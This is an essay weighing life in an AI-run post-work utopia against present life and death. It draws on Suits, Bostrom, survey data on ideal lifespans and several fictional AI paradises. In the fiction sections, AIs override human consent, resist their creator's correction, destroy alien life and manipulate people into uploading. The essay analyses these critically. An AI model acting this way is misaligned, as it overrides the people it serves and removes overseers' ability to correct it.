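Near the beginning of the book, the Grasshopper describes a recurring dream in which everyone alive is playing a game without knowing it, and anyone persuaded of this ceases to exist. At the end he has a vision of Utopia, which Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. Some of the inhabitants come to think that if their lives are merely games, they are "scarcely worth living". They convince themselves, and then others, that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, and finally they outlaw the machines. Eventually everyone comes to believe that carpentry and science are necessary work, and games are once again just a way to pass the time.

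The same book therefore gives readers reasons both to want U and to dread it. If people play for the sake of playing, ending work removes an interruption, and U is what all the work was for. But play may be good partly as a rest from something that matters, as a holiday is good after a hard term. In that case, play would lose much of its value without work.

The closing vision by itself supports ranking present life above utopia and utopia above death (P > U > D). Life there is scarcely worth living, which still makes it better than death, and the utopians don't kill themselves. They bring back necessity, or at least the belief in it. The opening dream sounds more like death, but the people in it vanish without choosing to.

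We can get D > U by reversing the Grasshopper's argument. Suppose a woman is just the ant, no more and no less. In U there is nothing to provide for, so she can't be the ant, which for her is the same as dying. U is then about as bad as death, and worse if she also finds it humiliating to be looked after or to pretend that her work is needed.

Hardly anyone is only a worker, so her version of the argument is no better than his. But some people come close. In one of Suits's stories, two generals have retired to a town called Rien-à-faire (French for "nothing to do"), and one of them idly thinks about suicide.

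According to Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), Suits leaves us to choose between "delusion and oblivion". To escape that choice, the philosopher Deborah Vossen suggests that utopians could live meaningful lives by seeking to be "in the zone", completely absorbed in what they are doing. That would help during a game, but the utopians' complaint seems more likely to arise afterwards, when a player asks what it was all for.

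Suits could answer that the same question arises for needed work. A nurse saves a patient so that he can go home to cook, talk to his wife and play cards. If none of that is worth doing for its own sake, it is hard to see why saving him mattered so much.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes five kinds of utopia. One has excellent government and culture but still faces scarcity. A post-scarcity utopia has plenty of everything, and in a post-work utopia machines do almost all the jobs. In a post-instrumental utopia, no result requires human effort. In a plastic utopia, people can also reshape their own bodies and minds. U is a post-work utopia by definition and might become a post-instrumental one.

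In a post-work utopia, nobody needs people's labour, a condition Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he admits that this would remove "one source of purpose". But according to Hammerton (2024), he considers the problem relatively superficial. His solution is a culture that teaches people to enjoy hobbies, art, nature and conversation.

Deep redundancy is harder to live with because it affects hobbies too. Today even people who never need to work have to exercise to stay fit, study to learn Italian and, as Smith points out in a Times of Israel blog, brush their own teeth. In a post-instrumental world, tiny robots could train a man's muscles while he slept, and a machine could edit Italian into his brain. His only reason to go running would be that he liked it.

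Bostrom offers several answers, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* orders by how strictly a reader defines cheating. The least strict readers can choose intense happiness produced directly in the brain. Those who consider that cheating can appreciate art and science, perhaps with minds improved for the purpose, or just drink tea. Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

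Readers who also want difficulty and the chance of failure can have artificial purposes, which are goals that they or an AI set to give them something to aim at. For example, they could climb Everest on foot even though a machine could take them to the summit. Stricter readers want their efforts to make a difference to someone else. For them, Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs the mountain.

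The strictest readers want a purpose that nobody has set up for them. Religious rituals and duties to the dead can provide one. For example, if a woman hoped that her descendants would remember her, a machine can't do that for them.

These answers may not be enough to give life meaning. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, people must produce something of value in the world to have meaningful lives, and fully redundant people would produce nothing. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than we do. On his own theory of meaning, that can be enough. Hammerton finds this theory plausible but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals or say how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure.

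That weighing decides where U ranks. Suppose present life scores 6 for experience and 6 for purpose, utopia scores 10 and 2, and death scores 0 for both. If purpose counts for a share *w* of a life's value and experience for the rest, present life is worth 6 and utopia is worth

10(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 10 − 8*w*.

Utopia is better than present life if *w* is below a half and worse if *w* is above a half. Even if only purpose counts, utopia scores 2, which is still better than death. If utopia scored 0 for purpose and nothing else counted, it would tie with death. So a lack of purpose can explain P > U, but explaining D > U takes something worse, such as the humiliation the ant might feel. A reader of the Astral Codex Ten review thought that purposelessness would be a real problem in utopia but that "better off dead" was a straw man.

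### Raising a child beside a better parent

Another reader of that review remarked that people tend to find raising their children the most meaningful part of their lives. A father might be raising a three-year-old daughter in a world where AI could do nearly everything a parent does. The AI would never be tired at four in the morning. It would notice that she was ready to read weeks before he did, and it would answer her fortieth question about the moon as patiently as the first.

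Much of a father's role survives in a world where nothing needs doing. His daughter wants *him* to watch her swim, and nobody else can do that for her. He knows which toy elephant has to be on the left side of the bed, and they have jokes that nobody else understands. None of this depends on his being the best parent available, any more than it does now.

In the utopia, he would lose her dependence on him. Today, if he didn't get up at four, perhaps nobody would. There, he would get up knowing that someone more competent was already by the bed. He could still make sacrifices for her, but she would rarely need them.

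Someone learning the violin can refuse to have the skill edited into her brain without harming anyone else. But if a father refuses AI help so that his daughter still needs him, she gets a more tired parent and learns to read later. In Suits's terms, he has volunteered for an unnecessary obstacle, but she hasn't. People who want a purpose that involves others therefore can't simply make their own lives harder, because the others may be worse off as a result.

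A father would probably do best to give the machine the tasks in which his daughter mainly needs a good result and keep those in which she needs him. He may worry that she will come to prefer the machine's stories to his. He could still insist on reading to her, but it would have to be for her sake.

### Needed purposes and invented ones

The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten found Bostrom's pledge "a little gimmicky". The person who makes the pledge creates the need only to give the climber something to do, and could cancel it at any time. The reviewer suggested a more natural version, in which an athlete competes for a community that cares about the result, as in the World Cup.

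People do care about invented goals. Bostrom observes that more people cheer a soccer goal than cheer the eradication of a disease. This shows that an invented goal can be exciting, but cheering is a poor measure of how much something matters. Most fans would surely choose ending malaria over winning the World Cup.

Critics of utopia can fairly say that needed purposes, unlike invented ones, leave someone worse off if nobody pursues them. Research Outreach attributes a blunt form of this view to Suits's ants, who reject a future of games because they think games, unlike work, are unimportant.

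The best reply is that people are needed only when someone else is in trouble. A firefighter's purpose requires fires, and if she would be sorry to see them end, she should remember the people caught in them. This is a strong reason to choose U for humanity, even if one would rather have P for oneself. She may still lose something, since she can be glad that the fires have stopped and also miss her job.

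A purpose is not inferior just because someone chose to create the need it serves. Parents choose to have a child who will need them, and a climber halfway up a mountain needs to get down only because she chose to go up. These needs are real because nobody can end them just by deciding to.

Bostrom briefly suggests that utopia could create such needs by setting aside areas where its technology doesn't work. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could really die, and the reviewer imagines farmers who would go hungry if their corn failed. But if the dying climber shouts that she has changed her mind and rescuers come, she was never in much danger. If they don't come, the utopia lets her die when it could easily have saved her. The reviewer suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, and wonders whether people should be allowed to go without one.

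These areas would suit people who miss danger or hard work. They would do less for someone who wants to be useful to the wider world, because the farmer needs her corn only while she stays away from the free food outside.

Games might also become less satisfying in a world with enough knowledge. The reviewer imagines a computer that could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would ever lift. A contest might then be decided by whether someone had missed a training session to attend a funeral. If people could buy better bodies, athletes would spend much of their time arguing about which bodies were allowed. But team games would be harder to predict, and people could still agree to play without consulting the computer, as chess players do now.

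Some readers of the review suggested engineering minds so that everything felt purposeful. One reader objected that this was Nietzsche's "Last Man", who becomes happy by suppressing whatever in him might protest. Another asked whether anyone would refuse to have every experience filled with deep meaning. People who would refuse the pill for pleasant experiences would probably refuse this too.

Chace doubts that a solved world will ever exist, because in the past every solved problem has revealed several new ones. That may be right, but if AI can solve the new problems too, it is little comfort to someone who wants to be needed. Politics seems more likely to give people a lasting purpose. Someone has to decide whether climbers may go without a safe word, and people may want to decide that themselves even if a machine would decide better. To do so in U, however, they would have to withhold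 some decisions from the AI.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper, also proposes reserving some work for people. AI would do repetitive, dangerous and monotonous tasks, and people would do those that bring joy and meaning. The paper's remedies for loss of purpose include guaranteed jobs and collective limits on technology. A worker who keeps old people company really is needed if they would rather have a person than a machine. But if the government switches off a machine so that a clerk can do the filing, her job is much like Bostrom's pledge, and she will probably know that she isn't really needed. Suits's utopians also brought work back by law, but it satisfied them only once everyone believed it was necessary.

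## AI-run paradises in fiction that people want to leave

Suits's utopians could outlaw their machines because they still governed themselves. In three stories that people discovered online, the characters have lost that power to an AI that offers them health, safety and pleasure. Some of them want to leave its paradise or never enter it.

### A world where nobody may die

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel that the programmer Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002, a superintelligent computer takes Caroline from her deathbed into a paradise where she can have anything except the sense that her life has meaning. The computer, Prime Intellect, follows Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which require it to protect humans from harm, so it makes everyone immortal once it learns to rewrite reality.

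About six hundred years later, Caroline's sport is "death jockeying", whose players die elaborately and painfully. Under a Death Contract, Prime Intellect won't rescue her until the instant of death, then restores her completely. After learning that Prime Intellect destroyed distant alien life as a possible threat to humanity, she makes a hard journey to Lawrence, the man who built it, and finds that he can't control it. They work out how to force it to undo everything, and wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people and nothing that people made. They have several children. Lawrence dies after 42 years and Caroline after 73.

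Caroline ranks a mortal life above the paradise, but she gets a different mortal life from the one she lost. Prime Intellect found her on her deathbed, so returning her to her old life would have given her very little time. Her ranking of death is less clear, because her deaths in the sport are temporary and Prime Intellect never offers her a permanent one. She could rank death below the paradise (P > U > D) or above it (P > D > U).

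Roger Williams, in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, explains that his characters are angry because they can no longer grow in any direction that interests them. Lawrence can't fix the computer, for instance, and a man called Fred can't kill anybody. In the restored world, another day of life is worth working for because Lawrence and Caroline can't be sure of having it. But most people would be glad that Fred can't kill, so blocking somebody's growth isn't always a fault in a utopia.

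Prime Intellect abolished death without asking Caroline, and she likewise abolishes the paradise without asking anyone except Lawrence. If the billions of other inhabitants have ceased to exist, she has chosen P for two people and D for everybody else, including those who were enjoying themselves. A mortal world for volunteers would have given her what she wanted without taking the paradise away from anyone else, but Prime Intellect couldn't allow it because the volunteers would have died.

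Caroline may never have escaped Prime Intellect's world. The novelist, Roger Williams, suggests that in an unwritten ninth chapter she and Lawrence might wake up back there, having spent their mortal lives in a setting Prime Intellect built to keep them happy. *So what happend to the Transmigration?* describes his plan for a sequel based on roughly this assumption. Caroline would then have found 73 years of worthwhile life inside the utopia, because she believed she could die. Williams expects she would be furious to find out, which makes sense if she cares whether her life is what it seems, as many people who refuse Nozick's experience machine do.

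### Happier by next week

Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009) is about an AI that rearranges people's lives without asking them. Stephen Grass wakes in a cell to find that he has stopped ageing and a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back. He shares the cell with an impossibly beautiful woman, who came into existence five minutes ago, and a withered figure that speaks for the AI. The AI's maker wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, such as never to tamper with anyone's mind. The AI has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as partners designed for them could, so it has sent the men to Mars and the women somewhere far away, and created such partners for both.

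Stephen loves his wife, Helen, and they have a daughter. People will need decades to rebuild the technology to reach each other, and the AI tells him that Helen won't wait. It also tells him that humanity will be considerably happier, starting in about a week. The AI knows that people would have wanted a different program, but its maker never told it to care about their objections. One of the 107 precautions makes it die once 90% of people have asked it to. They do so within minutes, but everything it has done stays in place.

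Prime Intellect takes away both people's consent and their self-government, while Yudkowsky's AI takes away only their consent, because the men on Mars can make their own laws after it dies. Their world therefore isn't quite an AI-run utopia (U), since no AI remains to run it. Stephen at first prefers his present life to the utopia (P > U), but if the AI is right, he will soon prefer the utopia (U > P). He asks for the AI's death, but nothing suggests that he would rather be dead himself.

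Many readers who commented would have accepted this world in place of the present one. One had trouble thinking of any reason not to prefer it. Another acknowledged that some people would lose by the change but thought others would gain much more. A reader who was unwillingly single didn't think it sounded like a failure at all. Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably press a button to swap the present for this world, because people are dying now and the swap would allow more time to build a better AI. He seems to have valued it mostly as a safer position from which to try again.

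One objector replied that possessions, friends and a wife are part of who a person is, so an AI that took them away would have "quite nearly killed me". This reader ranks life in the utopia close to death. Another person would refuse better friends if it meant never seeing her present ones again, but thought that a year after a forced exchange it might not seem so bad. Both judgments could be right. Not wanting to lose her particular friends is a reason of the kind Cohen defended, and after a year she could have the same reason to keep the new ones.

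In *seq rerun failed utopia 42*, a later discussion of the story, a reader complained that even a five-year-old would ask about "my friends who are girls". Another suggested the AI could reply that Stephen wouldn't miss friends he had never met. That is true, but the same reply would excuse taking anything from anyone, including a child from its parents.

Two readers proposed variations that help show what people object to. In one, the AI re-sorts the existing population into happier couples and keeps the old couples apart, without making any artificial partners. In the other, it introduces the artificial partners to an otherwise unchanged Earth, where anybody can ignore them. Someone who rejects the first world and accepts the second objects to the force, or to losing the people she already loves, rather than to artificial partners.

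Consent usually protects people because they know more about their own lives than whoever wants to rearrange them. In an AI-run utopia the AI knows better, so anyone who still objects to the lack of consent must think consent matters for its own sake. That is a good reason not to create such a world. It is a weaker reason to think life there is bad, since nobody agreed to be born into the present world either. It is an even weaker reason to put everyone back a year later, because that would force them to move a second time.

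### An AI that asks first

The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal*, a My Little Pony fan story by a writer called Iceman, asks for people's consent before uploading their minds. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and Hanna, the head of the studio, builds an AI version of the game's ruler, Princess Celestia. The AI's only goal is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and it promises that this will be completely consensual. When people accept, it uploads their minds into the game, where they live as ponies among friends it has made for each of them.

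But she understands human psychology so well that, as TV Tropes points out, she could arrange events so that almost anyone would agree, however reluctant they were at first. Suppose that moving would be good for half of all people, by their own present values, and bad for the other half. If an ordinary salesman persuades 80% of the people it suits and 10% of the people it doesn't, then 89% of those who say yes have chosen well. If she persuades 99% of the first group and 98% of the second, just over 50% of those who say yes have chosen well. People's agreement is then almost no evidence that moving is good for them.

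Their new friends are real people, unlike the simulated company in an experience machine, and they really do like the person she made them for. But they had no say in that, and neither did Stephen's new partner. One reader of his story disliked creating conscious beings for a purpose, because it seemed to limit their power to decide their own lives, but wasn't sure the idea made sense. Nobody chooses the character they start with, so it would matter more whether a friend could later lose interest and leave.

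According to TV Tropes, some readers took Iceman's horror story for wish fulfilment and needed the horror explained. These readers presumably rank life in the utopia above present life (U > P).

| Story | What people gain | What they lose | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Immortality and almost anything they want | Consent, self-government, the possibility of dying | P > U for Caroline, with D unclear |
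| *Failed Utopia #4-2* | Youth, safety, ideal partners | Consent, spouses, friends and relatives of the other sex | P > U for Stephen at first, and U > P for many readers |
| *Friendship Is Optimal* | Satisfying lives, devoted friends | A free choice about entering, human company as it was, self-government | U > P for those she persuades |

### Being governed well

*AI Utopia is Hell* (rationalists.nz) assumes that the machines are perfectly obedient and that nobody lacks food, health care or entertainment. It still calls the result "a living hell", because people would be pets without any control over their future. This may look inconsistent, since people who command obedient machines have a great deal of control. The writer could answer that people who let a machine do all their thinking gradually stop making the decisions.

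Some people would feel this loss before the utopia existed. In *Should we automate discussion about utopia?*, the blogger croissanthology suspects that it would be cowardly to let an AI work out what a good future is, if courage is something we want in that future. But the blogger also admits that doing so would be fine if it worked, and that later generations might find the hesitation silly.

In a country with 40 million voters, one vote almost never changes a result, so handing the government to an AI would take very little power from any one citizen. But she would no longer belong to a group that decides for itself. Many people care about that, and have fought for independence from foreign rulers without expecting to be richer or to hold office.

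This is a serious reason for P > U but a poor one for D > U, because millions of people live under dictators they can't remove, and few of them think they would be better off dead. An AI could rule for ever, though, whereas dictators die and regimes fall. Roger Williams thinks Lawrence's real failure was to build an AI that stopped him from fixing what was wrong with it. Permanence makes every other fault worse, but people can still have good lives if there is little to fix.

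### Trying it and then deciding

One reader complained that Yudkowsky had cheated, because being trapped would make almost anything a dystopia. If people can leave, life in the utopia should be at least as good as death, because anyone who dislikes it can still choose to die.

The value of an exit depends on where it leads. Suppose death is worth 0 to a woman and her present life is worth 60. U is worth 100 to her if it suits her, which has probability *q*, and −20 if it doesn't. A trial itself does her no harm.

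| Ways out of U | Value of entering | Better than death if | Better than present life if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life or death | 60 + 40*q* | always | *q* is above 0 |
| Death only | 100*q* | *q* is above 0 | *q* is above 60% |
| None | 120*q* − 20 | *q* is above 17% | *q* is above 67% |

The freedom to die is enough to stop life in the utopia from ranking below death, but it does little to make it better than present life. For the utopia to rank above her present life, she needs to be able to return to that life.

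The argument assumes that she will judge U by the same values after the trial as before it. When a reader of Yudkowsky's story asked what was so bad about a few decades apart, another answered that the worst part was that the couples wouldn't want to reunite by then. The AI had kept its promise not to tamper with minds, but it had designed surroundings that would change them just as thoroughly. A woman who dreads becoming someone who is content in U won't be reassured by an exit she will never want to use. Ordinary life changes people too. A woman who moves abroad for a year may decide to stay, but no one designed the foreign country to keep her there.

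There may also be no ordinary life to go back to. In *Friendship Is Optimal: Always Say No*, a spin-off by another writer, Defoloce, human civilisation has all but collapsed because most people have uploaded, according to TV Tropes. Suppose someone values ordinary life at 60 when everyone is there, and proportionally less as people leave, while she values life as a pony at 40. If 35% of people love the idea of uploading and go, ordinary life falls to 39 for her and she follows them. If the rest feel as she does, the world empties with everyone's consent, although 65% of people would have preferred everyone to stay. This is plausible, since Weijers's respondents were much more willing to enter the experience machine once their families and friends had gone.

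Some people also could not use death as a way out. A woman may be content to die at eighty but unable to kill herself, because her religion forbids it or because she couldn't do that to her children. In P, she dies without having to choose it. In U, where death is optional, she would face a decision she doesn't want year after year, and she might reasonably prefer a life that ends by itself.

Finally, some people object to the arrangement itself rather than to how it would feel. They would learn nothing relevant from a visit, because they already accept that U would be pleasant. Dying would also do little to resolve their objection. If a man thinks it a disgrace for humanity to live under a machine's care, the disgrace continues after his death, and he can no longer protest it. His objection supports P > U for humanity, but it supports D > U for himself only if he also finds it degrading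 to take part.

### When the author picks the flaw

A story can show that a ranking makes sense, but not that real people would share it, because the writer decides how the characters feel. Readers can understand why Caroline, who has everything she asks for, might want a mortal life instead, but Roger Williams made her feel that way. Yudkowsky likewise decided that 90% of people would want the AI in his story dead. In the later discussion of that story, a reader who loved his wife "A LOT" still doubted that a forced divorce would make nearly everyone react that way, and guessed that the AI must also have abandoned the children.

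Writers also have a professional reason to spoil a paradise. The forum essay *how the ethisizer almost broke story*, by a professional storyteller, quotes Yudkowsky's remarks that nobody would want to live in any utopia yet written and that writing manuals insist on conflict. All The Tropes' *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes him as saying elsewhere that the best story and the best life "will be produced by different criteria". A happy marriage can be good to live in even though it makes a dull novel, and the same may be true of a utopia.

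A utopia may sound unappealing even if it has no flaw. Karnofsky explains in *Visualizing Utopia* that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe people living in very different ways, and alien. *Eutopia is Scary* similarly warns that something about even a successful future would shock us. A reader's discomfort is therefore weak evidence that life in U would be bad.

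Yudkowsky suspected that readers who liked his failed utopia were being contrary, and wondered whether they would have attacked the same world if he had called it a success. An experiment could test this by giving the story to two groups of readers under different titles.

The most useful way to examine such a story is to change it so that people can leave, then ask whether the character still objects. Suppose Prime Intellect gave Caroline a real, mortal Earth and let anyone who wished join her. If she still wanted to end the paradise for the people who stayed, she would be objecting to how others choose to live, and she should give them a reason. Otherwise, her complaint was that she couldn't leave.

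## Surveys of how much people want in a perfect world

Surveys let people say for themselves what they would want in a perfect world, whereas a novelist decides both what a paradise contains and how its people feel about it. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked thousands of people to choose their ideal life without practical limits. Most chose well below the maximum, and the median ideal lifespan was 90 years.

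If people want only about three-quarters of a good thing, a world of plenty may appeal to them less than its supporters expect. But people may give modest answers for other reasons, and in surveys about longer life, adding a few words to the question can change the result completely.

### Three-quarters of a good thing

Hornsey's team tested the maximization principle, the assumption that people would want as much as possible of any good thing if nothing practical stood in the way. Many economists make a similar assumption, that consumers try to be as happy as they can. The opposite view goes back at least to Aristotle, who thought the best amount often lies between too little and too much.

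The 2,392 people in Study 1 lived in the United States, Australia, Russia, Peru, Chile, India, Japan, Hong Kong and mainland China. The researchers told them to think carefully about "the ideal life that you'd want to live". One question was "If you could choose your level of health, what level would you choose?", answered on a scale from 0 (completely unhealthy) to 100 (completely healthy). Similar questions covered freedom, self-esteem, happiness (where 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever") and pleasure (where 100 meant "continuous pleasure"). Participants also wrote in their ideal IQ and how long they wanted to live, either as a number of years or as "forever".

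Study 2 repeated the questions in 27 countries. The paper's abstract gives 6,239 participants, but the method section gives a final sample of 5,650, which excludes people who failed an attention check.

In both studies, average ideals mostly fell between 70 and 80. In Study 1, more than a third of people chose complete health, but fewer than one in ten chose complete happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, higher than that of roughly 93% of people but far below the highest ever recorded. The median ideal lifespan rose from 90 years to only 120 when participants imagined a magic pill of eternal youth, and 29.3% wanted to take the pill and live forever. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*, Hornsey summarized the findings by saying that people "wanted about 75% of a good thing".

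### Holistic cultures and others

The researchers had predicted lower ideals in what they call holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions teach that good and bad depend on each other, that everything changes, and that a person is part of a larger whole. Someone who expects good and bad times to alternate may see little point in asking for only good times.

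The results matched the prediction. On the five scales combined, people in holistic cultures averaged about 74 in Study 1 and 72 in Study 2, compared with 80 and 78 in other cultures. The difference was consistent but small, accounting for only 3–4% of the variation between people. The difference was much larger for lifespan with eternal youth, where the median answer was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 in the others.

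The lifespans people wanted in individual countries fit the theory less well. Indonesia isn't a holistic culture by the study's definition, and its people had some of the highest ideals for themselves. Yet the median lifespan they wanted, given eternal youth, was 100 years, the same as in Japan and South Korea. Mexicans had the highest ideals of all, but their median was only 110. Peru's median went from 150 in the first study to 500 in the second. When many people answer "100" and many others answer "forever", a few different answers can move the median by centuries, so the figures for single countries are not very reliable.

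### Moderation, imagination or habit

For some traits, it is easy to understand why people prefer a moderate amount. A woman who would want to grieve when her father dies shouldn't ask for "no sadness ever". That answer, at the top of the scale, describes a strange life that utopia as defined here (U) doesn't promise.

Health is harder to explain, because U does promise a world without disease, yet nearly two-thirds of people in Study 1 chose less than complete health. A few may believe that illness teaches patience or sympathy, but it seems unlikely that most would turn down a cure for that reason.

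Respondents may instead have started from what they know and chosen something somewhat higher, since few people can picture being 400 years old. A lifespan of 90 is a little longer than people live now, and the diagram shown with the IQ question labelled 160 "exceptionally gifted".

A third possibility is that people avoid the ends of scales and write 80 when they mean "very good". Hornsey's team replies that the cultural differences also appeared in the written answers, which had no scale. They add that Indonesians and Filipinos, who might share any Asian habit of choosing middling numbers, gave high ones, and that holistic cultures didn't give lower answers about the ideal society.

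These replies are fairly convincing about lifespan, but less so about IQ. In Study 2 the two groups of cultures differed by only three IQ points, and the difference was no longer clearly significant. South Koreans had the lowest ideals on the scales (64) but asked for the third-highest IQ of the 27 countries (132), as we would expect if they tend to avoid high numbers on scales.

The replies also address only the differences between cultures, so people everywhere might still use 80 to mean "very good". In Study 1, the average ideal for society was about 72 across nine traits, including morality, national security and the absence of crime. Ambition and new technology may have pulled the average down, but it would be odd if many people wanted some crime in their perfect society.

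Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking everyone who chose 80 for health whether they would accept a free move to 100. Those who refused would have a real preference for moderation, while those who accepted would only have meant 80 to describe very good health.

Even a real preference for moderation doesn't settle whether U is better than present life (P). Suppose a woman's ideal level of pleasure is 75, and she likes a life less the further it is from that level. If U would be at 85, she would prefer it to a present life at 60, but not to one at 70. She could also probably reduce her pleasure in U, whereas people in P often can't increase theirs.

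### How long people want to live

In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about treatments that would let them live to 120 or beyond. Most (56%) said they would not want them, though 68% thought most other people would. The median ideal lifespan was 90 (BenefitsPRO, 2013). Answers were similar twelve years later. In Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025), 8,750 adults answered the question "If you had a choice, what age would you want to live until?" 29% wanted to reach 100, and 16% wanted to die before 80.

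The questions didn't say what condition people would be in. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, suspected that people were picturing extra years of frailty. They offered 1,000 Americans a choice between living to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. About 65% chose to live to 85 if only the mind or only the body would stay young. If both would stay young, 80% chose 120 or more, including 42% who chose to live indefinitely.

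In a second sample of 1,500 people, 74% wanted to reach 120 if health was guaranteed and 57% if it wasn't. This difference is much smaller than in the first survey, perhaps because the first survey explicitly described frailty. Few people want a young mind in a failing body, or the reverse, but a question that omits health doesn't prompt them to consider either.

The newest survey supports the idea that health comes first. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,000 American adults for National Geographic. If they could, 61% would pause their biological age, but 64% would choose a shorter life without physical or mental decline over a longer one with frailty.

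Worries about old age can lead people to want a shorter life than normal. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* describes a 2018 survey of 1,500 Japanese people, whose average desired lifespan was 77, below the Japanese life expectancy of 81 for men and 87 for women. Those who wanted shorter lives tended to be more worried about money, illness and loneliness. U would remove the worries about money and illness, so a person who wants to die at 75 today might want to live much longer there.

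*My hobby* reports a poll by the LessWrong user leogao with a more generous premise than any of these. It asked Americans whether they would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth", and told them to assume that "you could still change your mind at any time" if they got bored. Of those polled, 66% said yes, 14% said no and the rest were unsure. By contrast, *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension* reports a YouGov finding that one in five Americans agreed with the bare statement "I want to live forever".

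| Survey | What the question promised | Share who wanted no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Survey reported in the New York Times in 2012, cited by Donner and colleagues | Nothing about health | Under 1% |
| YouGov | Nothing about health | About 20% |
| Hornsey and colleagues, Study 1 | Eternal youth | 29% |
| Donner and colleagues | A young mind and body | 42% |
| leogao | Perfect health and youth, and a way out | 66% |

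Health can't explain all of this rise, since the surveys also differed in whom they asked and how people could answer. Someone who would like 500 years could say yes to leogao's question but would have written "500" in answer to Hornsey's. The option to die probably matters too, because it addresses Williams's fear of endless boredom. leogao wanted the question to say that people could die at any time, but the polling company objected, so the wording became vaguer. Nobody asked the same question without that option, so we don't know how many people said yes because of it.

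### Company and access for everyone

Some people might refuse a long life because they would outlive their families. In a poll for an advocacy group, *National Survey Results* (2025), Public Policy Polling asked 755 American voters how long they would want to live if "you and your loved ones were to maintain good health". Even then, 40% wanted to live for 80 to 90 years, 29% for 90 to 100 and only 17% for more than 100.

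Differences between the surveys may explain why this result is so far from Donner's, in which 80% of people wanted to reach 120. Public Policy Polling promised good health, which at 95 could still mean the health of a 95-year-old, while Donner offered youth. The answer choices also differed. Public Policy Polling's went up in ten-year steps and stopped at "over 100", which makes 100 sound extreme, whereas Donner's jumped from 85 to 120, which makes 85 sound short. The poll promised health and company together, so it can't show how much company adds. The experience-machine surveys in which family and friends had already left suggest that it may add a good deal.

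On another question in the same poll, 60% of voters said they would definitely or probably take drugs targeting ageing if the drugs were safe, affordable, effective and "available to all", while 25% said they would not. In the National Geographic survey, about two-thirds worried that only the extremely wealthy would get such treatments, though people with that worry could still accept a treatment themselves.

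leogao's results bear this out. People who didn't want to live forever often mentioned overpopulation and inequality, so leogao ran a version that declared both problems solved. The answers barely changed. leogao suspected that the real objection was a general feeling rather than a specific problem. One reader had a simpler explanation, that people were answering for themselves and one more immortal wouldn't overcrowd the planet.

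People seem to consider the effects of longer lives on society when a question is about everyone. In Pew's 2013 survey, 51% thought much longer lives would be bad for society and 41% thought they would be good. In the National Geographic survey, 41% saw benefits for society if people lived beyond 150, and about a quarter disagreed.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey that asked 198 Britons to choose between possible worlds. 69% preferred a world of 2 million people who live for 100 years to one of 64 million who live for 75. When the longer lifespan was 200 years, support for the smaller population fell to 52%. The researchers say the preference began to reverse after 150 years, but in a sample this small, a split of 52% to 48% is a difference of about eight answers. The survey shows that support for longer lives weakens as lifespans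 increase, but it doesn't show that most people oppose them.

### Robots, magic and ten times the income

Polls about AI come closer to U, because they ask about work and abundance. leogao asked whether the world would be better or worse if everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well, while robots did everything nobody wanted to do. Of those who responded, 51% were in favour and 25% were opposed, whereas leogao had expected at least 80% in favour.

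The robots may have reminded people of losing their jobs, so leogao tried a version in which magic produced the goods without taking them from anyone. Support fell to 38%, with 34% opposed. A third version gave everyone ten times their present income after inflation, and 39% were in favour and 19% opposed. These were small polls, and leogao doesn't name the company that ran them, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

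Readers of the post suggested that many people get their sense of purpose from work. That may explain some of the opposition to the robots, but it can't explain why only 39% wanted ten times the income, since in that version everybody could keep their job. Some people may have thought that if everyone became richer, nobody would be better off. Others may have noticed that income gaps would also grow. The gap between someone earning $20,000 and someone earning $200,000, for example, would go from $180,000 to $1.8 million.

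Another reader compared the questions to a phone call offering 50% off car insurance. Everybody would like the discount, but most people hang up because they don't believe in it. This would explain why magic did worse than robots. A "no" may then also be a judgment about the person making the offer. Researchers could check this by asking people who said no what they expected to go wrong.

A much larger poll found less enthusiasm for a world without paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports that Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Even among younger people and non-voters, the most enthusiastic groups, fewer than 30% welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests. Worries about income may explain the difference, since leogao's question promised a high quality of life. But respondents also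 preferred guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income, although either would pay the bills, so it seems that many want the work itself or dislike paying people who don't work. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls another of Blue Rose's AI polls a "Democratic Party messaging document", which is a reason to look for the same pattern in other polls.

In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), nearly 1,000 voters said in their own words what people should do for a living and for a sense of purpose if AI keeps taking over work. Many named caring for others, and many named skilled trades. In U, plumbers would no longer be needed, but people who keep lonely neighbours company might be.

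### Wanting the benefits and refusing the technology

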